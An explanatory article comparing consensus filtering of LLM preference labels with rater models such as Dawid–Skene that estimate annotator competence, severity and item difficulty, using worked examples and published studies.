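# Estimating annotator competence and severity versus filtering preference data by consensus

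## Preference labels, disagreement and kinds of error

Developers use preference data to train large language models to give answers that people judge to be good. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. Several annotators often judge the same pair, and they often disagree.

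Developers can handle this disagreement by filtering for consensus or by fitting a rater model. Consensus filtering keeps only the majority label, or only the pairs on which annotators agree and the annotators who agree with the others, and discards the rest. A rater model keeps every label and jointly estimates the quality of the responses and the behaviour of each annotator, including competence (how often they give the correct label) and severity (whether they give lower scores than others regardless of quality). The choice depends on which approach better preserves the judgment of annotators who are right about a pair when most others are wrong, and which better reduces systematic error. Systematic error points the same way across items or annotators, so more votes do not average it out.

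### How annotators record a preference

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says the largest decision in collecting preference data is whether to ask for rankings, which compare responses with each other, or ratings, which score each response on its own. Most developers train on rankings. A typical ranking form has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which left no midpoint for a tie. Even when annotators record how strong a preference is, many projects keep only its direction, labeling one response "chosen" and the other "rejected".

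Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. For each pair, they then chose one of six degrees of preference or "neither response is valid". The researchers left out "equally good" because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. The two formats carry different information, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same seven options for more than 40,000 pairs, with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

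### How a model learns from the labels

Most training methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a quality score and derives the chance of winning from the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(quality of A − quality of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences in quality. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also point out that the formula assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it gives a specialist and a hurried novice the same chance of choosing A.

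Developers use the formula to train a reward model. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score, and adjust the model to minimise −ln σ(score of chosen − score of rejected) over the whole dataset. Reinforcement learning then trains the main language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from its original version.

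Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use the separate reward model. It scores a response y to a prompt x as β·ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The score measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. DPO puts these scores into the same loss.

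Suppose five annotators split 3 to 2 in favour of A. If the developer keeps all five labels, the loss for that pair alone is lowest when A leads by ln(3/2), about 0.41 points, which gives A a 60% chance of winning. This treats the split as a sign that the responses are almost equally good. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, as it would after a 5 to 0 vote. Neither method accounts for the possibility that the two annotators who preferred B knew something the others did not.

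A wrong label also affects training more than a correct one. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each correction by σ(score of rejected − score of chosen), and the reward-model loss has the same property. If a model already scores the better response three points higher, a correct label has a weight of about 0.05 and a wrong label about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. As the model improves, a larger share of its remaining corrections comes from pairs with wrong labels.

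### Why five annotators might split

For example, five annotators might compare two responses to the prompt "Which planet has the shortest day?" Response A is a single line that gives Jupiter, at just under ten hours. Response B names Mercury and explains in a fluent paragraph that it is the closest planet to the Sun. Response A is correct; Mercury has the shortest year, not the shortest day. Two annotators choose A and three choose B, but nobody can tell why from the tally.

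An annotator may have slipped, by skimming or pressing the wrong button. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees tended to attribute such errors to fatigue or to shortcuts like judging by keywords. Preference labels can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. We would expect a rate of 68% if people chose their usual side four times in five. But the sample is small, and participants were choosing the answer they would like to receive, with no fact to check.

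Unlike a slip, an error caused by lack of knowledge recurs. An annotator who confuses the shortest day with the shortest year will choose Mercury again next week, and so will others with the same confusion. Response B is also worded more confidently, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

If a severe annotator marks both responses down by the same amount, severity cannot explain this split, because the deductions cancel in a direct comparison. Severity matters when annotators judge responses one at a time. If the five annotators had marked response A, the bare one-line answer, as acceptable or unacceptable, three lenient ones might have passed it and two strict ones failed it, even though all five saw the same merits in it.

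The annotators may also have read the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who thought the task was to reward a full explanation could choose B without believing what it says about Mercury.

Differences of this sort seem to be common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of open-ended requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. By their criteria annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these divided pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

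| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |

The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately on them. The percentages still suggest that carelessness doesn't cause most disagreement over chat responses.

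Annotators who are fully informed and attentive can still disagree because their values differ. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other offers suggestions. Values hardly matter for a question about the rotation of planets.

Finally, an annotator may have no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, three times and given it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When a form has no tie option, annotators who see a fine distinction have to report it, but those who see no difference also have to choose a label.

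The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues would retrain or remove annotators who fail to follow instructions, but rewrite instructions that are ambiguous. They also separate out items that contain too little information for anyone to judge, a problem that removing annotators does not fix.

### When a minority can be correct

The two annotators who chose Jupiter are a correct minority because the length of Jupiter's day is a matter of fact. Arithmetic problems, code that can be tested, and tasks with a clear enough rubric also have correct answers. For these tasks, a developer can obtain gold items, whose answers are known independently of the annotators' votes. Lambert notes that for mathematics, developers can build pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

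Another MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. If three annotators preferred the long response and two the short one, the two would be in the minority, but nothing would make them correct. A rater model estimates a latent label, meaning the correct label that nobody observes directly, and this comparison may not have one.

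Lambert observes that the chosen response in a preference pair is often only better than the alternative, not correct, and that both may be wrong. So even for a factual prompt, the correct label depends on what the instructions ask. If they put truth before style, the three annotators who chose Mercury were mistaken. If they ask only which response is more pleasant to read, the three may have answered correctly, and the fault lies with the instructions.

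When truth comes first, majority opinion cannot determine the correct answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a language model to know about the misconception, but not to present it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

### Random and systematic error

Random error varies from one judgment to the next and favours no direction. If each of five annotators independently has an 80% chance of giving the correct label, the majority is right 94% of the time, and adding more annotators brings that figure closer to 100%.

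Now suppose the confusion between days and years is so widespread that each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing Jupiter. The majority of five annotators is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. This is systematic error, and adding votes makes the wrong label look more secure.

Slips tend to be random. Errors from gaps in knowledge or misread instructions are more likely to be systematic, because annotators often half-remember the same facts and all receive the same instructions. But even inconsistent ratings can skew in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave milder ratings of harm.

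The effect of averaging also depends on which labels are averaged. A severe annotator rates everything too low, but averaging that annotator's labels with those of lenient annotators can cancel the error. Averaging across the pool will not remove a bias that all its annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

Not every skew in the data is an error, either. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, which would be a small systematic error. They also suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were right.

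### Agreement and accuracy

An agreement rate measures how often annotators give the same label, which can differ from how often they are correct. If two annotators each give the correct label with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% whether p is 0.8 or 0.2. Two annotators who share every misconception can agree all the time and be wrong whenever a misconception applies. In the terms that Harvey and colleagues take from measurement theory, agreement is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement repeats) but not of validity (whether it is correct).

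Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). Zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. The figures below use a weighted version, in which large differences lower κ more than small ones. The rating figures come from *HelpSteer2* (2024).

| Labels | κ at first | κ after cleaning | Source |
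|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref preferences | 0.268 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.706 | *HelpSteer2* |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | 0.890 | Wang and colleagues |

The rise from 0.489 to 0.878 came entirely from deleting labels and pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, and then dropped pairs whose average was zero. No annotator revised a label, and nobody compared the labels with known answers. If four annotators had given −3, 2, 2 and 3, the procedure would have removed the −3, whether that annotator had pressed the wrong key or had been the only one to notice a fatal mistake.

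Unanimous annotators can also be wrong. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. When such a pair has a correct winner, one group must be wrong. If all the pairs with opposite winners had a correct one, the groups' average error rate on the 2,885 pairs would be at least 4.6%. Each group had only two people, and many of the pairs are matters of taste, so this figure is more an illustration than a measure of accuracy.

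On 300 preference samples, *TaP* (2025) found higher agreement between model annotators (over 90%) than between people (nearly 80%). The models may be more accurate, or they may make the same mistakes, and the agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which.

Agreement among annotators still carries some information. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, a domain expert judged 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the majority label on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Unanimous labels were therefore more reliable than contested ones by the expert's standard, although what counts as hate speech is itself a matter of judgment.

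## Filtering by consensus

Developers filter by consensus because they expect labels that annotators agree on to be right more often than disputed ones, as they were in the hate-speech study. Depending on the filter, developers discard minority votes, whole items, individual ratings or all of an annotator's work.

### How the filters work

Majority vote is the simplest filter. A developer collects an odd number of labels for each pair and keeps the majority label. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann et al., 2025) describes repeated labeling followed by a majority vote, or a variant of it, as the most common way to ensure label quality. In the example of the planet with the shortest day, Mercury becomes the label and the two votes for Jupiter are discarded.

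Under a unanimity rule, the developer keeps a pair only if every annotator chose the same response. The rule would remove the planet question, so a model would learn neither the wrong answer nor the right one from it. The rule also discards a lot of data. It would remove more pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 than Zhang and colleagues counted as divided, because their count left out pairs on which annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences.

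If annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can drop outlying ratings instead of whole pairs. The usual method is to average the ratings that lie closest together and ignore the others.

A developer can also remove annotators by measuring how often each one agrees with the rest across many items, then deleting all the labels of anyone below a threshold. People who click at random agree with others on about half of all pairs, so this method catches them, but it also deletes any correct labels that a removed annotator gave. Some developers filter by the confidence that annotators report instead of by agreement, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) ranked people by how attentive they seemed. Training with DPO on data from the most attentive 80% gave an average reward over 10% higher than training on data from everyone, and a win rate roughly 5% higher.

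Finally, a committee of models can check existing human labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested a committee of six public reward models. Each model scores both responses and votes against the label if it scores the rejected response higher. The developer can treat a pair as mislabeled when more than half of the models vote against its label, or only when all six do. The developer then either removes the pair or flips its label.

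### Filtering in the HelpSteer datasets

For *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia researchers combined several of these filters. Three annotators rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. Their vendor, Scale AI, had people review every annotation at least twice, and removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

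The last step raised κ for helpfulness further, from 0.706 to 0.791. Deletion alone explains this rise, whereas the earlier rise also reflects clearer instructions for difficult cases. The researchers describe the two-point limit as a compromise, because annotators can differ in taste without misunderstanding the task.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues applied similar rules to preferences on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). In their example, a pair is rated −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three ratings are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is removed. This rule removed 10% of pairs. They removed another 22% because the average of the three closest ratings rounded to zero. This happens with ratings of −1, −1 and 1, so a two-to-one majority for the first response can be too weak to keep a pair. After both steps,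 7,118 pairs remained.

Wang and colleagues kept the same limits for HelpSteer3-Preference. They reasoned that if the closest three ratings still spread too widely, the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. In the latter case, the annotator who did notice it may be among those whose ratings the filter discards. A lone dissenter can still remove a pair in one situation, by voting that "neither response is valid."

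### Which errors remain

Suppose five annotators judge each pair independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right on 83.7% of pairs. All five agree on only 17% of pairs (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), but just 1.4% of those labels are wrong. Keeping only the unanimous pairs therefore looks like an excellent filter for a developer with plenty of data.

Now suppose 10% of the pairs are misleading, like the question about the shortest day, and each annotator is right about these only 30% of the time. Nothing changes for the other 90%.

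| Rule | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among those kept | Share of wrong labels from misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from one annotator | 100% | 34% | 21% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 23% | 36% |
| All five agree | 17% | 11% | 88% |

A stricter agreement rule leaves fewer errors, but a larger share of them are systematic. Out of 10,000 pairs, all five annotators agree on about 1,705 and are wrong about 190 of these. Of the wrong labels, 22 come from the 9,000 ordinary pairs and 168 from the 1,000 misleading ones. Annotators who are each wrong 70% of the time agree unanimously as often as annotators who are each right 70% of the time, so misleading pairs make up 10% of the data both before and after filtering. Adding annotators barely lowers the error rate. With nine, unanimity keeps 4% of pairs, and 10% of their labels are still wrong.

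On about 2,115 of the 10,000 pairs, the majority is wrong but at least one annotator is right. Majority vote mislabels all of these pairs, and the unanimity rule drops them. Both rules therefore lose every correct minority judgment, even though they make the dataset more accurate on average.

Strict filtering can even increase the share of wrong labels. If each annotator is right about misleading pairs only 10% of the time, the five agree on 59% of the misleading pairs but still on only 17% of the ordinary ones. The filter therefore keeps misleading pairs at a higher rate, and 29% of unanimous labels are wrong, compared with 25% of majority labels.

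Removing annotators who disagree has a related weakness. Suppose each annotator in the table's example is compared with the majority of five typical colleagues. Someone who is right about every pair agrees with that majority 77% of the time. Someone who is right about every ordinary pair but wrong about every misleading one agrees 84% of the time, and so ranks higher. A threshold low enough to keep typical annotators, who agree 63% of the time, would also keep both of these people, but a higher one could remove the only annotator who never makes a mistake.

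These proportions are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that annotators err independently on any given pair.

### Evidence in favour of filtering

Filtering changes both the quality and the quantity of the data, so a fair test compares filtered data with unfiltered data of the same size. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, ran such a test on a dataset called Donkey. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each of 10,000 open-ended prompts. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, each chose the better response, and they agreed on 63% of the pairs. Yin and Shi then trained copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, on different selections of these labels.

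They tested the trained model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and the harder Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares its answers with those from versions of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length on AlpacaEval 2. Before training, the model scored 37.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 47.5 on Arena-Hard.

| Labels used for training | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
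| Both reward models agree | 6,000 | 52.2 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Reward alone | 6,000 | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| ArmoRM alone | 6,000 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Skywork-Reward alone | 10,000 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| ArmoRM alone | 10,000 | 49.3 | 60.0 |
| Agreed labels, plus random labels for the other pairs | 10,000 | 51.2 | 58.0 |

At equal size, the agreed pairs did better on both benchmarks. They also beat the full 10,000 pairs on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard, Skywork-Reward's labels for all the pairs scored five points higher.

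The last row helps show how useful the contested labels were. All three sets of 10,000 pairs have the same labels where the reward models agreed, and differ only in the labels for the contested pairs. Averaged over the two benchmarks, ArmoRM's labels for those pairs did about as well as random ones (54.7 against 54.6), while Skywork-Reward's did better (56.4). So the contested pairs held useful information, but the benefit depended on which reward model's labels were used.

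The advantage of the agreed pairs on AlpacaEval 2 also depends on the judge. They led Skywork-Reward's full set by four points with Qwen2-72B as judge but trailed it by 1.4 with Llama-3.1-70B. Requiring a third model to agree reduced the data to 4,000 pairs and the AlpacaEval 2 score to 50.8, and requiring a fourth reduced them to 3,000 pairs and 46.7. Yin and Shi attribute the lower scores to the shortage of data, which is plausible, but they did not compare these smaller sets with unfiltered sets of the same size.

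In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered far more aggressively. Three copies of one model scored each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. They kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, and as a bad example if all three were at most 4, provided the scores were also close together. Only 1,871 of 54,236 responses passed.

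Training Mistral-7B on these responses raised its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked out of ten, from 7.41 to 7.50. Training on the same number of responses lowered the score to 7.10 when they were random and to 7.18 when they were chosen for helpfulness alone. GPT-4o also judged the new model's answers better than those of a version trained on 10,000 ordinary preference pairs in 50% of comparisons, and worse in 27%.

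The benefit also depended on a fourth copy of the evaluator, which deducted up to 0.15 points for flaws in a response. Without that step, the trained model scored 7.24, which is worse than with no training. With Llama-3.1-8B, even the complete method slightly lowered the MT-Bench score, from 7.85 to 7.80. Mistral's score for mathematics fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have marked down long derivations. If so, the filter discarded good responses because of their length.

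A filter can also change the mix of tasks in a dataset. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that a single reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the existing labels in four widely used datasets. They built a new mixture from five datasets by keeping pairs that the reward model agreed with and that also passed tests of quality and difficulty. The mixture was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and gave a slightly higher average score on 14 benchmarks. But a Llama model trained on it was worse at following instructions and writing code than one trained on TuluDPO. The share of prompts that ask for information had fallen from 49% to 29%. When the researchers put back 20,000 examples, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality, the new model beat the TuluDPO one on both skills.

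#### Removing or flipping a label

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Removing the pairs that most of the committee voted against gave the best scores on all four datasets. On HelpSteer2, it raised the average from 6.51 to 6.83. But when they repeated this with four other language models, three scored lower on HelpSteer2 after cleaning than before.

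Flipping the same labels did worse than leaving the data unchanged on three of the four datasets. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee rejected in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label achieves nothing. Some of the rejected labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

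Flipping labels worked well in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) because people had verified part of the data first. Annotators checked fewer than 500,000 pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on only these verified labels. For tens of millions of unverified pairs, they kept a label if the gold model agreed with it and so did either a group of language models or their best other reward model. They also tried flipping the labels that failed this test.

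To audit the filter, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge random samples of the kept and flipped pairs. They did the same for filters built from other reward models:

| Models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older reward model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older reward model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
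| Best other reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best other model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models worked no better than using the better one alone. When the combined models flipped a label, people preferred the original label four times in ten, which may be why flipping did so badly in Yeh and Li's tests. The gold model alone came close to the best result, and a second model added only two to four points. Human verification therefore seems to have mattered more than agreement between models.

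Another experiment supports the same conclusion. A reward model averaged 83 across several benchmarks after eight rounds of data curation with human guidance, but its score levelled off at 74 to 75 when Liu and colleagues used only models to filter the data.

### What the tests cannot show about correct minorities

Most of these experiments measure model quality after training, which is weak evidence of whether filtering removed correct minority judgments. In the worked example, requiring unanimity cut the error rate from 34% to 11% but also deleted every correct minority judgment. A model trained on the filtered labels could well score higher on a benchmark, and no one could detect the loss from that score.

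Yeh and Li acknowledge that they cannot calculate how many bad labels a method catches or how many good ones it wrongly rejects, because nobody knows the correct labels in their datasets. The wrongly rejected labels would include those from a correct minority.

The Donkey study may have no correct minority, because its prompts are open-ended and both responses are good. Yin and Shi say that agreement between the reward models does not separate "correct" labels from "wrong" ones. The study is evidence about learning shared tastes, and it can't be used to estimate how often a filter discards labels from annotators who know the answer.

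Some studies treat the majority as correct from the start. Liao and colleagues predicted which image annotators were about to disagree with the eventual majority, using signs such as an ambiguous image or a long stretch of work. Cancelling those assignments in advance could eliminate 35% of the repeated labels and still reproduce more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This reduction is impressive if dissent is mostly error, and their theory assumes that annotators are right at least half the time. But on an item that misleads most annotators, the method would treat a correct dissenter's label as unnecessary and might never collect it.

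The audit by Liu and colleagues comes closest to what we need because people checked the labels themselves. They rejected 14% of the kept labels, but the audit reports only overall agreement and does not separate out pairs on which an earlier minority had been right. It would also miss any misconception that the auditors shared with the filter. Yao and colleagues warn that their own method can likewise inherit any biases its evaluators share.

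A direct test would use gold items that most annotators get wrong. Researchers could count how many of the correct minority labels each filter keeps, then check whether a model trained on the filtered data gives the right answers. None of the studies above reports such a count.

### Why developers still filter

Filtering is easy to carry out and explain because a developer just chooses a threshold and applies it, with no statistical model to fit. If annotators are about equally competent and err independently, even a plain majority vote works well. Where data are plentiful and most errors are slips, an error rate of 1.4% may justify discarding 83% of the pairs.

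Filters also work on data that a rater model cannot use. Estimating someone's competence requires knowing which labels that person gave, and preferably having other people's labels for the same items. Many datasets have only one label per pair and do not identify the annotator, but a committee of models can still check them. Even when annotators are identified, they may have judged too few of the same items to be compared. About 1,000 people worked on *HelpSteer2*, and any two of them rarely judged many of the same samples.

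Filtering by consensus is also cheap when models do the checking. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume that a human-verified label costs 50 cents and an automatic check costs one cent. At those prices, verifying a million pairs by hand would cost $500,000, while filtering them automatically would cost $10,000. Consensus among human annotators is much less economical, because the developer pays for every label before discarding some of them.

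Developers can also combine model judges with human reviewers, and pay people to look only at the disputed pairs. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), two model judges scored preference pairs on four qualities. The researchers kept a pair if both judges approved it and gave no score below 3 out of 5, and sent it for manual review if the judges disagreed about keeping it. A reviewer can then keep a good pair that one judge rejected. But if both judges approve a bad pair, it goes into the training data without review.

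## Estimating each annotator's competence

A majority vote weights every annotator equally. If some annotators are much more accurate than others, a developer can keep all the votes and use a rater model to estimate each annotator's competence, so that accurate annotators get more weight.

### If competence is known

Suppose a developer already knows each annotator's competence p, perhaps from a long test on gold items, and considers A and B equally likely to be correct before seeing any votes. An annotator votes for A with probability p if A is correct and with probability 1 − p if B is correct. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If the annotators err independently, the developer can multiply these factors together. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

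ln(odds that A is correct) = total of ln(p/(1 − p)) for the A votes − total of ln(p/(1 − p)) for the B votes

The developer weights each vote by the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and chooses the label with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions.

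An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so four of them have a combined weight of 1.62. If the first annotator chooses A and the other four choose B, A leads by 1.32. That gives odds of about 3.75 to 1, so A is correct with probability 0.79, compared with 0.95 if the other four had not voted. It would take eight annotators who are right 60% of the time, all choosing B, to outvote the first.

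Over many pairs, the weighted vote of these five people is right 95% of the time, because the best annotator's vote always decides the result. Their majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

An annotator with a competence of 50% gets a weight of zero, because their votes are no more informative than coin flips. Below 50% the weight is negative. Someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as someone who is right 80% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse their votes. If one label is more common than the other, the developer adds the logarithm of its prior odds. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption.

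### The Dawid–Skene model

Developers usually know neither the correct labels nor each annotator's competence, though knowing either would let them estimate the other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together. They were working on patient records, where answers contain errors and the true answer may be unavailable. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes their model as the foundation of many later methods.

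The model has a latent label for each item and a frequency for each label, meaning how often it is the correct one. It also has a confusion matrix for each annotator. Here is a possible matrix for someone who tends to choose whichever response comes first:

| Better response | Chooses first | Chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 60% |

A vote from this annotator for the first response multiplies its odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A vote for the second multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. On a log scale, a vote for the second response carries more than twice the weight of a vote for the first, because this annotator rarely chooses the second by mistake.

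For a single item, the model gives the observed votes this probability:

P(votes) = sum over labels k of [frequency of k × product over annotators of P(annotator's vote | k is correct)]

Multiplying these probabilities across all items gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that this is a "naive Bayes" model, which assumes that the votes are independent once we know the correct label. The product includes only the votes that people gave, so not every annotator has to judge every item.

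To fit the model, a developer looks for the frequencies and confusion matrices that make the observed votes most probable. No formula gives them directly, because the correct labels are hidden. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which they called "slow but sure". The algorithm alternates between inferring the labels and re-estimating the frequencies and confusion matrices.

### One round of expectation-maximization

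In this example, five annotators judge four pairs. Pair 4 contains two answers to the question about which planet has the shortest day. Answer A is Jupiter, which is correct, and answer B is Mercury.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli | Share of votes for A | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | 20% | 11% |
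| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | 80% | 89% |
| 4 | A | A | B | B | B | 40% | 62% |

To keep the arithmetic short, each annotator has a single competence instead of a confusion matrix, and A and B are equally common.

The algorithm needs a first guess at the latent labels, and the vote shares are a natural choice. They give Jupiter an initial 40% chance of being correct.

The maximization step re-estimates each annotator's competence as the average probability of the labels that person chose. Ana's four choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, so her competence is 0.70, and Ben's is the same. Cara's choices have probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so her competence is 0.60. Dev's and Eli's are also 0.60.

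The expectation step then infers the labels again, using log-odds weights. Ana and Ben each have a weight of 0.85, and the others each have 0.41. On pair 4, Jupiter's two votes total 1.69 and Mercury's three total 1.22, so after one round Jupiter has a 62% chance of being correct.

The new labels raise the estimates for Ana and Ben further, and the process repeats:

| Round | Competence of Ana and Ben | Competence of Cara, Dev and Eli | Probability of Jupiter |
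|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 82% | 57% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 52% | 99.7% |

With more rounds, the estimates approach 100% for Ana and Ben and 50% for the other three. The model has recovered a correct minority judgment, but its estimates also imply, from only four pairs, that Ana and Ben never make mistakes. Nobody checked any of the answers, and the model gives Ana and Ben more weight only because they agreed with each other every time.

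If each annotator has a full confusion matrix, the maximization step estimates every cell. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this procedure to preference labels. For each possible correct label, the researchers calculate how often an annotator gave each answer, weighting every comparison by the probability that the label is correct. Each annotator's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which holds the probabilities of correct answers. The researchers leave out pairs whose most probable label is a tie, because preference training needs a winner.

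Each round of EM makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Developers therefore often run it from several starting points, or start it from gold items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human labels to combine the answers of two language models. With only two annotators, it was impossible to tell from the votes alone which model to trust when they disagreed.

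### A single competence for each annotator

A confusion matrix grows quickly with the number of possible answers. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose from seven options, so a full matrix would have 42 free numbers per annotator. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes two smaller versions. One has a separate accuracy for each correct label, which would mean seven numbers here. The other has a single accuracy for all labels, as in the example with Ana and Ben.

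With two possible answers, the full matrix has only two free numbers, so using a single number saves little. With more answers, the saving can matter a great deal. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reports that the Dawid–Skene model overfits, meaning that its estimates reflect chance patterns in the data, and offers models with fewer separate matrices as a remedy. However, a single number hides one-sided habits. The annotator who favours the first response would have a competence of 75% if the first and second responses were correct equally often, and all of that annotator's votes would get the same weight.

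### Item difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model has no term for how hard an item is, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added one in a model they called GLAD:

P(annotator is correct) = σ(ability × easiness)

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. An annotator with an ability of zero always guesses, and one with a negative ability tends to give the wrong answer.

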